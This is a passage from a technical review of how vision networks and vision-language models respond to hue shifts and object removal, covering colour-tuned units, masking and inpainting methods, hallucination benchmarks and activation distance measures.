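Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence that training matters. They continued training three of the networks on pictures with random hue shifts, mostly under 30 degrees. The share of unchanged answers, averaged over all shifts, rose from 43 to 59% for AlexNet, from 66 to 78% for VGG16 and from 66 to 77% for ResNet18. Adding random saturation changes raised the gains to 19, 13 and 12 points. Accuracy on unedited pictures barely changed, so the task had not required the networks' earlier sensitivity to colour.

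In one variant, they retrained only the last three layers of AlexNet and left the convolutional layers fixed. Retraining with random hue shifts alone raised the share of unchanged answers from 43% to 53%, over three-fifths of the gain from retraining the whole network. The convolutional layers gave the same activations before and after, so the hue curve through those layers would have been identical even though the network changed its answer 57% of the time before retraining and 47% after.

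### Colour-tuned units

In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk looked for colour-sensitive units in VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16. They compared each unit's average activation on colour photographs with its average on greyscale copies, and classed the unit as colour-sensitive if the difference was more than twice the standard deviation for its layer. About 7.1% of units qualified, and the percentage varied little from layer to layer.

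That steady share is weak evidence about whether colour matters less in deeper layers, because the threshold is relative to each layer's own distribution. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 5% of cases lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. The average size of the difference is more informative, and it fell with depth, while units became more specific to particular kinds of object. But this average is based on raw differences in activation, so it also depends on how large a layer's activations generally are.

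Engilberge and colleagues then gave the network 100 plain images, each a single hue. Most colour-sensitive units had a simple response curve with one or two peaks, even in deep layers. One deep unit responded to yellow, and the photographs that activated it most were all of yellow buses.

In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about depth, finding high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. The methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Flachot and Gegenfurtner varied the colours within the image patches that excited each unit most, whereas Engilberge and colleagues averaged over ordinary photographs, most of which would hardly excite a unit for yellow buses. A layer can therefore be insensitive to colour on average even if some of its units depend on it heavily.

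The preferred hues also changed with depth, from a broad spread in early layers to mainly blues and oranges in late ones. If a unit's response peaks at orange and falls off smoothly on either side, a small hue shift will change the response least for orange objects, where the curve is flat, and more for red and yellow ones, where it is steeper. The mug's original colour would then affect how much a 10-degree shift changes the unit's response. In a related result, Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that the networks were more likely to misclassify pictures after a colour change if those pictures activated colour-sensitive units.

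Units tend to prefer the hues that are common in the training pictures. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) examined a convolutional version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The hues its colour-selective units preferred had nearly the same distribution as the hues in ImageNet photographs (correlation 0.965). A large hue shift can therefore move a picture's colours to hues that few units prefer.

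CLIP also mislabelled grey, black and white shapes on coloured backgrounds. When Arias and colleagues tested which colour it assigned to such a shape, it chose the background's colour 99.8% of the time. A hue shift could change such a model's answer about a grey mug by changing the colour of the counter behind it.

### Copies of the same unit in different hues

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that some units are hue-rotated copies of one another. In InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, each unit in one family responds to a spot of one hue surrounded by the opposite hue. One unit might respond most to red on cyan, and another to green on magenta. Families of hue-rotated units appear up to the seventh or eighth layer. Where two of these families connect, each unit in the later layer receives excitation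 from the unit for the same hue, inhibition from units for slightly different hues, and almost nothing from the rest.

A hue shift passing through such a family moves activity from one unit to another. The distance between the two sets of activations may be large even though the layer has lost nothing. This is equivariance, and in symbols a layer Φ is equivariant to a hue shift T when

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x)

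where T′ is some regular rearrangement of the layer's outputs. Invariance is the special case in which T′ changes nothing.

Equivariant layers preserve information about colour that invariant layers discard. Suppose three copies of a filter, tuned to red, green and blue versions of the same shape, output (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) for a red mug. A 120-degree hue shift turns the mug green and changes the outputs to (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), the same numbers in a new order. Later layers can get the shape from the numbers and the colour from their order. An invariant layer might keep only the largest number, which is 0.9 for both mugs, so a later layer that received only that output could not tell which mug was red.

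Some units in InceptionV1 combine inputs across hues. Olah and colleagues describe a horizontal line detector that is excited by horizontal colour contrasts of every hue and inhibited by vertical ones. A hue shift can therefore change the detector's inputs much more than its output, while other units still carry colour information to later layers.

Lengyel and colleagues built such copies into the network. Their layers apply every filter in several hues, usually three, 120 degrees apart. They tested the network on handwritten digits in red, green or blue. It had to name both the digit and its colour, and some combinations had very few training examples. The equivariant network got 91.4% right, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary one, because it could use what it had learned from a common red 4 to recognise a rare blue one. An invariant version scored 29.4%, close to the one in three expected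 from a network that recognises every digit but guesses the colour.

Discarding colour can also help. In another test, each digit had a typical hue with random variation around it, and the task was to identify only the digit. Once the standard deviation of that variation reached 48 degrees, the invariant network did better than the equivariant one, because colour had become mostly noise.

On photographs, the effect of a hue shift depended heavily on the subject. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet fell from 69.7 to 54.7% accuracy, averaged over all shifts. This relative drop of 21.5% closely matches the figure from Mertens and colleagues for the same design. When trained to distinguish 102 kinds of flower, the ordinary network fell from 66.8 to 13.4%, though some of its answers arguably should have changed if colour is what separates two species. The equivariant version fell from 68.2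 to 33.3% on the flowers. Random colour changes during training improved robustness much more than the equivariant design did, keeping the ordinary network at 68.4% on shifted flowers. Combining the two raised accuracy to 73.9%.

The equivariance in these networks was only approximate, because rotating a filter around the black-white line can produce the same impossible colours as rotating a pixel. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, shifted the input image instead of the filters and reduced the error more than a thousandfold. They also extended the approach to saturation and luminance, which are harder because they don't wrap around. A fully saturated colour can't become more saturated, so the shift has to be clipped. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) avoids clipping by mapping both scales onto closed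 loops, which makes the equivariance exact for hue, saturation and luminance.

### Recent image encoders

Networks without any special design also respond to hue in a regular way. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) shifted the hue of objects through the full colour wheel and tracked the activations. Because the hue returns to its starting point after 360 degrees, the activations trace a closed loop, which a sum of waves can describe. The waves that complete one or two cycles per turn accounted for 84 to 88% of the variation, and the loops for different shapes lay in nearly the same planes. A compact module built on this structure estimated the hue of unfamiliar shapes with a median error of 3.4 degrees.

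Sun attributes much of the pattern to the input and the architecture, since an untrained network showed it more strongly than a trained one (0.976 against 0.868 in one comparison). An orderly response to hue is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything about colour. In all four pretrained networks that Sun tested, the structure was harder to use in deeper layers.

Vision transformers differ in how much colour structure they keep, and the training method seems to matter. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) showed eleven of them 330 standard colour samples and compared the distances between activations with a model of how people name colours, based on a survey of 2,496 participants. The match weakened towards the output in CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captions, and in DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. It held up only in masked autoencoders, which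 learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture and so have to reproduce its colours. At the output, the match was 0.67 for the masked autoencoders and 0.58 for the best of the others. The models also differ in data and size, so the training method may not be the only cause. A layer with a weaker match could still keep colour in an arrangement less like human naming.

They also trained probes to predict the colour of the main object or of the background in natural photographs. The caption-trained models did 12 to 14 percentage points better on the object than on the background, while the masked autoencoders did about equally well on both. The same encoders may therefore rank differently on a test that shifts the hue of the whole kitchen than on one that shifts only the mug's.

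Activations can also contain information about colours that are not in the picture. Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict an object's typical colour from a greyscale picture, then tested them on kinds of object held out of training. With one medium-sized DINOv2 model, the probe on the best layer was right 44% of the time after the full treatment, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The probe often predicted the typical colour of whatever object the encoder's activations suggested. If a probe still predicts "yellow" after a hue shift has turned a banana green, the layer may represent the banana but not its colour in the picture.

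Training an encoder as part of a vision-language model can change where colour information is found. In some of the models Chen and colleagues examined, colour became harder to read in the encoder but reappeared after the connecting network or inside the language model. Recording only the encoder would make it look as if the whole model had lost some of its colour information.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models on questions whose answers don't depend on colour. It used nine recoloured copies of each of 493 pictures, with the HSV hue shifted by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region. Recolouring the unrelated region is a useful control because it changes a large part of the picture without touching the relevant object.

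A model passed on a picture only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine copies. LLaVA-OV-0.5B, one of the smallest models, passed on 38.7% of the pictures, and the much larger InternVL2.5-26B on 83.0%. A model that gets the original wrong fails whether or not colour affects it, so some of the gap between small and large models comes from differences in ordinary accuracy. The shifts can also change brightness considerably. For example, a 120-degree shift would raise the mug pixel's luma from 88 to 156.

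### One set of activations, three tasks

*True Colours* (de Rooij, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested how colour edits affect the classification of paintings. De Rooij ran about 79,000 artworks through a pretrained vision transformer with fixed weights and trained three simple classifiers on the final class token, one each for the artist, the style and the genre (what the work depicts). He then shifted each picture's hue by a random angle between 20 and 340 degrees.

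The genre classifier was the most robust to hue shifts, and its accuracy stayed well above that of the artist and style classifiers. Artist accuracy fell from about 65% at a 20-degree shift to about 40% beyond 100 degrees, and style accuracy fell from about 55% to about 40%. The difference makes sense because recolouring a landscape doesn't change its genre, whereas a painter's palette can help identify the painter.

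All three classifiers worked from the same network, so a given hue shift changed their input in the same way. But it reduced accuracy much more for two of them than for the third. That difference depends on whether the change affects the features a particular classifier uses, not on the size of the change in activations.

De Rooij also measured how far the class token moved. Hue shifts and greyscale conversion moved it almost equally far on average (19.46 and 19.38), but 39.6% of styles were classified correctly after hue shifts and 35.5% after greyscale conversion. Random colour overlays moved it further (24.21) and reduced accuracy the most. He doesn't report the typical distance between unrelated paintings, so it is hard to tell whether 19 is large. Some of the originals were already grey, which pulls the average down. The ordinary HSV method of shifting hue changes brightness, although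 the thesis describes its hue shifts as preserving it. If de Rooij used that method, some of the lost accuracy may be due to brightness.

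## Object removal

A convolutional network takes a complete grid of pixels as input, so any object removed from a photograph, such as the mug, has to be replaced with other pixels. The removal curve therefore mixes the network's response to the loss of the mug with its response to the new pixels.

### Ways of filling the gap

The simplest filling is a flat patch, usually black, grey or the dataset's average colour. Zeros add nothing to a weighted sum, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this doesn't make black neutral if the network also adds constants to its sums, or if only part of the image is black. A black patch on a pale counter also has hard edges, which early layers respond to. If the patch follows the mug's outline exactly, it keeps the shape of the mug and its handle.

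Blurring a region avoids introducing an unfamiliar colour. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, replace each pixel in a region with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and fade the blur in gradually to avoid a sharp border. Larger edits have larger effects on average, so they fix the area and search for the region of that size that most affects the network's output. In a photograph of a porcupine, blurring about 20% of the image lowered the network's score roughly as much as blurring all of it.

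Blurring an object removes only part of the information about it. When Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs, they could still roughly tell what was in them. A blurred red mug is still a reddish smudge of about the right size in the right place. If blurring the mug barely changes a layer's output, the layer may be insensitive to the mug, or it may still be detecting it.

Zintgraf and colleagues fill the gap with likely pixels instead. They slide a 10-pixel square across the image. At each position they draw ten replacements for its contents from a statistical model of how pixels vary with their neighbours, using a slightly larger 14-pixel square as the surroundings. They average the network's probability for a class over the ten replacements and compare that average, p′, with the original probability, p:

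W = log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(p′ / (1 − p′))

If the probability of "mug" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, W is 2 − (−2), or 4. W is positive when the square contained evidence for the class and negative when it contained evidence against it.

A cruder version of the method takes each replacement from the same position in another photograph. It gave too much importance to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, for instance in a picture of a saxophone. When the replacement pixels are instead likely given the surroundings, a square scores highly only if it matters to the answer and is hard to predict. This works better for small details than for whole objects, because a square in the middle of the mug is surrounded by more mug, so the most likely replacement is more red glaze.

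Inpainting can remove the whole mug at once. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a typical method, which uses LaMa, an inpainting network, and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines drawn around the objects. The method widens the object's outline by about six pixels so that no coloured fringe remains, cuts out a square containing the object and some of its surroundings, uses LaMa to fill the hole, and pastes the square back. It excludes difficult cases, such as objects that overlap others or lie near the edge of the picture.

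An inpainted picture can look perfect even when the object has been removed poorly. The outline covers the mug but not its shadow on the counter or its reflection in the kettle, so both remain unless the researcher masks them too. The filled area may also contain invented objects. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that a generative model may replace a dog's masked snout with another snout, because a snout is what most likely belongs there. Similarly, if the mug stood on a saucer, the model might replace it with another mug.

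A synthetic scene avoids the need to guess what the picture would look like without the object. The researcher builds a kitchen in 3D graphics software, renders it with a mug on the counter, then deletes the mug and renders it again. The second render leaves out the mug's shadow and reflection and shows the counter that was behind it. Pixels well outside the mug's outline also change, because the mug no longer blocks light or tints the surface next to it, but these changes are part of removing a mug. However, a network trained on photographs may treat a rendered kitchen differently from a real one, with or without a mug. Many renderers also simulate light by random sampling, so two renders of the same scene will differ slightly unless they use the same random numbers.

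Vision transformers don't need the removed region to be filled in. Jain and colleagues cut the image into patches, give each token its position code, and then delete the tokens for the unwanted region before the first attention layer, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. The patches are square, so deleting the mug's tokens also deletes some of the counter. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the shape of the mask. That seems too strong, because the position codes of the remaining tokens still show, in principle, where the gap is.

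Dropping tokens also complicates the activation test, because no activations remain at the mug's position to compare with the original ones. The researcher can compare only the class token and the tokens for the rest of the kitchen.

### How much the mask itself matters

Jain and colleagues measured these side effects on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches. They removed patches in random order, most important first, or least important first. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

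As the black patches accumulated, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, chiefly "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the picture. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, so the loss of content can't be the main reason. The transformer's predictions stayed the same much longer, and when they did change, the new category was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

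ResNet-50 gave similar results with other fill colours, including the dataset's average colour and random colours. Blur reduced the problem but did not remove it. Part of the transformer's advantage comes from its design, since it did better than ResNet-50 even when its patches were blacked out. It did better still when the tokens were dropped.

Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches missing made it much more stable, but the result is a new network whose layers may work differently from those of the network under study.

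Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute a mask's effect to the content it removes, the colour it adds and the outline it creates. To reduce the effects of colour and outline, they designed layer masking, which is roughly the equivalent for convolutional networks of dropping tokens in transformers. At every layer, it discards values computed only from the masked region. It then fills a thin border just inside the mask with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the filters don't respond to a sharp edge that isn't in the picture.

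They tested it on ResNet-50 by removing 16-pixel squares from ImageNet photographs. The scores below are accuracies averaged over the range from no squares removed to all squares removed.

| Filling | Random squares first | Most important squares first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

When parts of the picture were replaced with black or grey squares, removing random parts did more damage than removing the most important parts. If the damage came from the lost content, removing the important parts should have done more. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the result to the shapes the squares form, since scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the important squares tend to form one solid block. With layer masking, removing the most important parts did more damage than removing random ones, as expected.

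No single filling method is best for every network. Another ResNet-50, trained on images with grey patches, scored 0.723 on random squares with grey filling and 0.605 with layer masking.

To isolate the effect of the outline, they masked the main object in each photograph, then made a second version with a broken mask. They broke the mask by cutting it into quarters and moving each to the opposite corner, which keeps the masked area the same but destroys the shape. If the network is nearly as accurate with the object's own mask as with the broken one, the outline is probably helping it. Breaking the mask also uncovers parts of the object, so the difference in accuracy for a single masking method is hard to interpret, and it is more useful to compare methods. On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the object's own mask and the highest with the broken one, which suggests that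 it reveals the least about the object's shape.

A mask in the shape of the removed object can still look like the object, most clearly with sunglasses and obelisks. The network often identified sunglasses correctly from a black patch and obelisks from a grey one. A mask's colour can also cause errors. With black masks, the network often mistook the prairie grouse, a brownish bird, for a black grouse.

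The network may represent a black mug-shaped patch on the counter as a black mug. The removal curve would then be too low in the later layers, and the network would appear insensitive to the mug's removal because it still represented a mug there.

### Controls for the mug

If a researcher removes the mug and some layer changes a lot, three control edits help show whether the missing mug caused the change.

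One control is to remove a patch of bare counter with the same area and outline as the mug, using the same filling. If the layer changes as much as it did for the mug, it is probably responding to the filling or to the size of the edit. If the filling is a flat color, this control also tests the effect of the outline, because a network that detects a mug where there was only counter must be responding to the shape. The control is weaker for inpainting, because replacing counter with more counter changes the pixels very little, while replacing a red mug changes them a lot.

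Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used a similar control inside vision-language models. They replaced the image tokens covering an object with an average token just before the tokens entered the language model. In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, this affected 8% of the tokens and cut the share of objects the model named correctly from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the same number of random tokens cut it only to 56.6%. Random tokens are scattered, though, so a compact patch of background would have been a closer match for an object.

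In the next control, the researcher removes the mug using the full procedure, including the inpainting, and then restores the mug's original pixels. The picture should look the same as the original, except for a thin ring of inpainted counter around the mug and any traces of resizing or resaving the file. If the activations still change noticeably, the procedure caused the change, not the mug's absence. This control doesn't test the quality of the inpainting behind the mug, because the mug now hides it.

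The researcher can also move the mug to an empty part of the counter. The kitchen still contains the same objects, but the picture changes in two places, so the move usually changes more pixels than the removal. A layer that responds about equally to both edits may represent what is at each position, while one that responds much more to the removal is more likely to represent whether there is a mug at all. The move should have a large effect in early layers, where activations correspond closely to positions. The moved mug needs a suitable shadow and a plausible place to stand, since a mug floating in front of the cupboards would be a different kind of edit.

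### What removal has revealed

To measure how much each part of an image raises or lowers a hidden unit's activation, Zintgraf and colleagues subtract the unit's average activation over the ten replacements from its activation on the original image.

In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, one feature map responded mostly to animals' eyes across different photographs, and another responded mostly to the background. In the last convolutional layer, only a few feature maps responded to any given picture. Removing an object could therefore drastically change a few of that layer's maps but have little effect on the layer's average.

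They also compared the network's final probabilities with the raw scores from which it computes them. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability of one class can fall because the evidence for it weakened or because the evidence for another class grew. For a photograph of an elephant, similar parts of the picture supported the raw scores of three kinds of elephant, while the differences between their probabilities came largely from the ears. If removing the mug lowers the probability of "mug", the raw score for "mug" shows whether the network found less evidence for that class.

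Removal has been especially useful for finding out how much networks depend on an object's surroundings. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested a classifier based on VGG-19 that judged which of 80 kinds of object were present in COCO photographs. For each object in a photograph, they made one copy without it and further copies that each lacked one of the other objects. They made all the copies with the same inpainting network and removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image.

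If a photo shows a desk with a keyboard and a monitor, the classifier's score for "keyboard" should be higher when the monitor is removed than when the keyboard is removed. This is the paired test applied to the network's output, since only one of the removals changes the correct answer. Both edits use the same inpainting method, so inpainting flaws are less likely to explain the difference than they would be if a removal were compared with a hue shift.

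The classifier often scored an object higher in a copy of the photograph without it than in a copy that still contained it. In one photograph, it scored "keyboard" at 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard present but the monitors removed. Over all objects, the copy without the object outscored at least one of the copies that still contained it in 34% of cases. This measure is strict, because a photograph with many objects gives the classifier many chances to fail, but the failure rate was still 24% when Shetty and colleagues used the average score of the copies that contained the object. For computer mice, the failure rate on the strict measure was over 90%, even though the classifier detected mice very well in ordinary photographs.

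Shetty and colleagues ran a similar test on a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the kind of thing it belongs to. Removing a car substantially changed how well the network outlined the road in 21% of cases and the sidewalk in 22%. They argue that inpainting flaws can't be the cause, because flaws would affect every category, and most removals had little effect on most other categories. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the areas filled in after removing cars may be larger or more flawed than those for most objects.

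Results on unedited photographs support their conclusion. They scored the network by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two regions cover. For sidewalks, the overlap was 0.67 in photographs with cars and 0.40 in photographs without. Streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, but training the network on pictures with objects removed raised the overlap to 0.46 in photographs without cars and barely changed it, to 0.65, in photographs with them.

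What fills the space left by a removed object can distort the results. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs and checked whether a network's list of the other objects stayed the same. The lists changed more for a ResNet-50 with black patches than for a transformer with dropped tokens. A researcher who had tested only the ResNet-50 with black patches could have attributed the whole effect to the loss of context, when some of it probably came from the patches.

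### Do vision-language models still report the object?

A researcher can remove an object from a picture and ask a vision-language model whether the object is there. The original picture matters as much as the edited one, because a model that always answers "yes" will be right about every original. One score in *BEAF* (2024), an early benchmark of this kind, therefore requires the right answer both before and after the removal. Another covers questions about objects that the edit did not change.

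Comparing the two pictures also guards against a weakness of ordinary tests. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly deleting many of a model's image tokens barely lowered its score on POPE, a standard set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. A model can evidently do well on such questions with only part of the visual information.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, He, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that models often fail the paired version of the test, still claiming to see objects after their removal. They attribute this to training that offers little guidance on recognising when something is absent.

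Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 COCO photographs from the models' training data. They then asked the models whether the object was in the image, and counted "no" as correct. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 was right 49% of the time, and three sizes of InternVL2 were right about 65% of the time. In the Qwen2-VL family, accuracy ranged from 94.2% for the smallest model to 64.2% for the largest.

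The researchers also trained linear probes on unedited pictures to detect whether an object was present, then applied them to the edited ones. Even in the last layer of the language model, the probes were right about 95% of the time, compared with about 81% for the model's own answers. So the activations contained the difference made by the removal, but the model often failed to use it. The researchers attribute this failure to the final step, which turns activations into words. But the probes were trained for this one question, and the cause might equally be that earlier layers store the information in a form the final step doesn't use.

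More recent models also make these mistakes, at least on hard cases. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part from a familiar object, such as the engines from an aeroplane, in 118 pictures. They made most of the edits with Nano Banana 2, an image-editing model, and discarded any that looked unnatural. Ten large models then had to classify the part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

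The models correctly reported the part as visible in 93 to 98% of the original pictures. On the edited ones, the share of correct "not visible" answers ranged from 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Models with similar scores could make different errors. When wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose "hard to see", while Qwen 3.5 Flash, which was correct 47.5% of the time, almost always chose "clearly visible".

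Extra evidence helped the models only somewhat. After their first answer, Guo and colleagues told them that an object detector had not found the part. Qwen 3.5 Plus improved from 48.3% to 73.7%, and GPT-5.2 from 57.6% to 64.4%. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no significant difference. In one case, a model zoomed in on an aeroplane's tail, where the horizontal stabiliser was missing, and concluded that its own crop had cut the stabiliser off. The test is small and deliberately difficult, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

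*ReactBench* (2026) gives examples of models being misled by a visible part that suggests the rest of an object, an activity that suggests its usual participants, or a scene that suggests its usual contents. The answer options also affect what a model says. In an example from *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B had to say what a woman was pushing. It answered "stroller" for the original picture and "none" once the stroller was removed. Without "none" as an option, it would have had to name something that wasn't there.

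### Reasonable guesses

One objection to all these tests is that a model may be right to infer an object it can't see. People do this constantly. Someone who sees a keyboard, a monitor and a stack of papers will assume there is a mouse behind the papers, and will usually be right.

The quality of the inference depends on what fills the gap. Suppose that nine in ten kitchens like the one in the photograph have a mug beside the coffee machine, so the odds of a mug are 9 to 1. A black patch over that spot is equally likely with or without a mug, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and it is sensible to guess that there was one. But if the photograph clearly shows bare counter there, and such a view is 100 times likelier when there is no mug, the odds fall to 9 to 100, or about an 8% probability.

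The objection is therefore serious for the black patches in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, which hide an object without showing that it is gone. It is much weaker against a good inpainting, and weaker still when the question is whether something is visible, as in the test by Guo and colleagues, because the answer doesn't depend on what is probably behind the patch.

Context can also be a reasonable guide when the object itself is hard to make out. Shetty and colleagues ran their classifier on images of 256 by 256 pixels, where a computer mouse may be only a few pixels across, so it was sensible for the classifier to rely partly on the keyboard. They describe some other dependencies as harmless; a pot without its plant does look more like a rubbish bin. But when they trained the classifier to put the copies in the right order, the strict failure rate fell from 34% to 25%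 with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, so at least that part of the dependence on context wasn't needed for accuracy on those photographs.

There is also evidence that models sometimes override visual information they have encoded. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed three small vision-language models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models almost always answered questions about these pictures incorrectly. The researchers then trained a separate network, using only ordinary photographs, to redraw a picture from the model's final-layer image tokens. For the altered animals, 93 to 98% of the redrawn pictures had the altered number of legs. This information had passed through every layer of the model, so a failure to encode it can't explain the wrong answers.

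The same paper describes the reverse failure. A model answered "red" when it was given a picture of a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the picture and give the rind's usual colour. A model that used context appropriately would have answered "green" here and counted the legs in the other pictures.

In the activation test, the later layers may still represent a removed mug because the coffee machine and the saucer predict it. The removal curve would then fall towards the output, much as it would if those layers were insensitive to mugs. Removing an object that the scene doesn't predict, such as a toy dinosaur on the counter, makes this less likely.

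To deal with the problem, Schaumlöffel and colleagues inpainted each object and kept only the cases in which all three of their models named it in the original picture and missed it in the edited one. This left 2,248 of 6,403 objects. The filter suited their study of how models use visual evidence. In the paired test, it would guarantee that every removal changed the output, but the removal curve is supposed to test whether removals change the output.

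## Measuring the change and comparing the two edits

To compare the recoloured kitchen with the kitchen without the mug, a researcher has to measure how far each edit moved a layer's activations. The choice of measure can decide the result, because in the same recordings a change may grow with depth by one measure and shrink by another.

### Distance, angle and relative change

Let a be the activations that a layer outputs for the original picture and b those for an edited copy, each a list of n numbers. The Euclidean distance works as it does for pixels:

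d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Cosine similarity treats the two lists as arrows and compares their directions:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Some papers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

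The two measures can give conflicting results. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) are a distance of 5 apart, but their cosine similarity is 1 because doubling every activation doesn't change the direction. If an edit only scaled all of a layer's activations by the same positive factor, cosine similarity wouldn't detect the change.

Cosine similarity also tends to be misleadingly high. Many layers output only zeros and positive numbers, so the similarity can't be negative, and a few units that respond strongly to every picture can push it close to 1 even for unrelated pictures. A value of 0.95 might mean that an edit had almost no effect at one layer, but that it had as much effect as switching to a different photograph at another.

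Relative change supplies the missing comparison:

r = d(a, b) / D

D is the average distance between the activations for unrelated pictures at the same layer. Dividing the change caused by an edit by D gives 0 if the edit left the activations unchanged, and 1 if it moved them as far as switching to another picture typically would. Values above 1 are possible.

The following numbers are invented:

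| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between unrelated pictures | 8 | 60 |
| Distance caused by the hue shift | 4 | 12 |
| Distance caused by removing the mug | 2 | 30 |
| Relative change, hue shift | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Relative change, removal | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The raw change from the hue shift triples between the two layers, from 4 to 12. But the distance between unrelated pictures grows much more, from 8 to 60, so the relative change falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Someone who plotted only the raw distances would miss this decrease and conclude that the network amplifies the colour change.

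To compare the two edits, the researcher can divide the change from the removal by the change from the hue shift at each layer. D cancels out, so she doesn't need to have measured it. In the example, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Only the trend across layers means much, because using a 20-degree hue shift instead of a 10-degree one would lower the ratio at every layer.

Raw distances also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose a unit replaces negative numbers with zero and passes positive ones through. Multiplying its incoming weights and any constant it adds by 10, then dividing its outgoing weights by 10, makes its activations ten times as large but doesn't change the network's answer to any picture. As *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out, rescaling a whole layer in this way can make the distance between two sets of activations any positive number. Dividing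 the distance by the length of the activations removes this effect. Relative change removes it too, because d and D grow by the same factor.

Neither remedy helps if the scale of just one unit changes, because that unit then counts for more in both distances. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation over many pictures would fix this, but it would also give a unit that hardly ever responds as much weight as one that responds often.

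The relative change also depends on which unrelated pictures are used to compute D. Other kitchens probably produce more similar activations than a mixture of kitchens, dogs and aeroplanes would, which makes D smaller and every relative change larger. A relative change of 0.5 measured against kitchens is therefore not equivalent to one of 0.5 measured against the mixture.

### What averages hide

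A layer can output hundreds of thousands of activations, so researchers often average them before comparing pictures. This can reverse the result.

In another invented example, a vision transformer has 196 tokens. Removing the mug moves four of them by 10 each, and the hue shift moves all 196 by 0.5. Within each edit, the tokens all move in the same direction. Over the full set of tokens, the removal produces a distance of √(4 × 10²) = 20 and the hue shift produces √(196 × 0.5²) = 7. If the researcher averages the tokens first, the removal moves the average by 40/196, or about 0.2, and the hue shift moves it by 0.5. Averaging therefore changes the removal's measured effect from almost three times that of the hue shift to less than half of it.

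Averaging before subtracting also lets opposite changes cancel. If the mug moves to the other end of the counter, activations may fall where it stood and rise where it now stands, leaving the average about the same. This is convenient when testing whether the layer registers a mug at all, but misleading when the mug's position matters.

Averages over units can likewise hide a drastic change in a few feature maps, as in GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer. An average change of 0.2 over pictures could mean that every picture changed by 0.2, or that a fifth of them changed by 1 and the rest not at all. Plotting the spread along with the mean takes little extra work and helps distinguish these cases.

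### Hue shifts and erased rectangles in the same networks

In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) applied both colour changes and deletions to the same three networks, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, and recorded what happened inside them. All three are older convolutional designs trained on ImageNet. The first of the two sets of edits consisted of erasing a rectangle, sharpening, shifting the pixels horizontally or vertically, converting to greyscale and blurring. The second consisted of changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, a mirror flip, a rotation of up to 10 degrees and a blurred oval.

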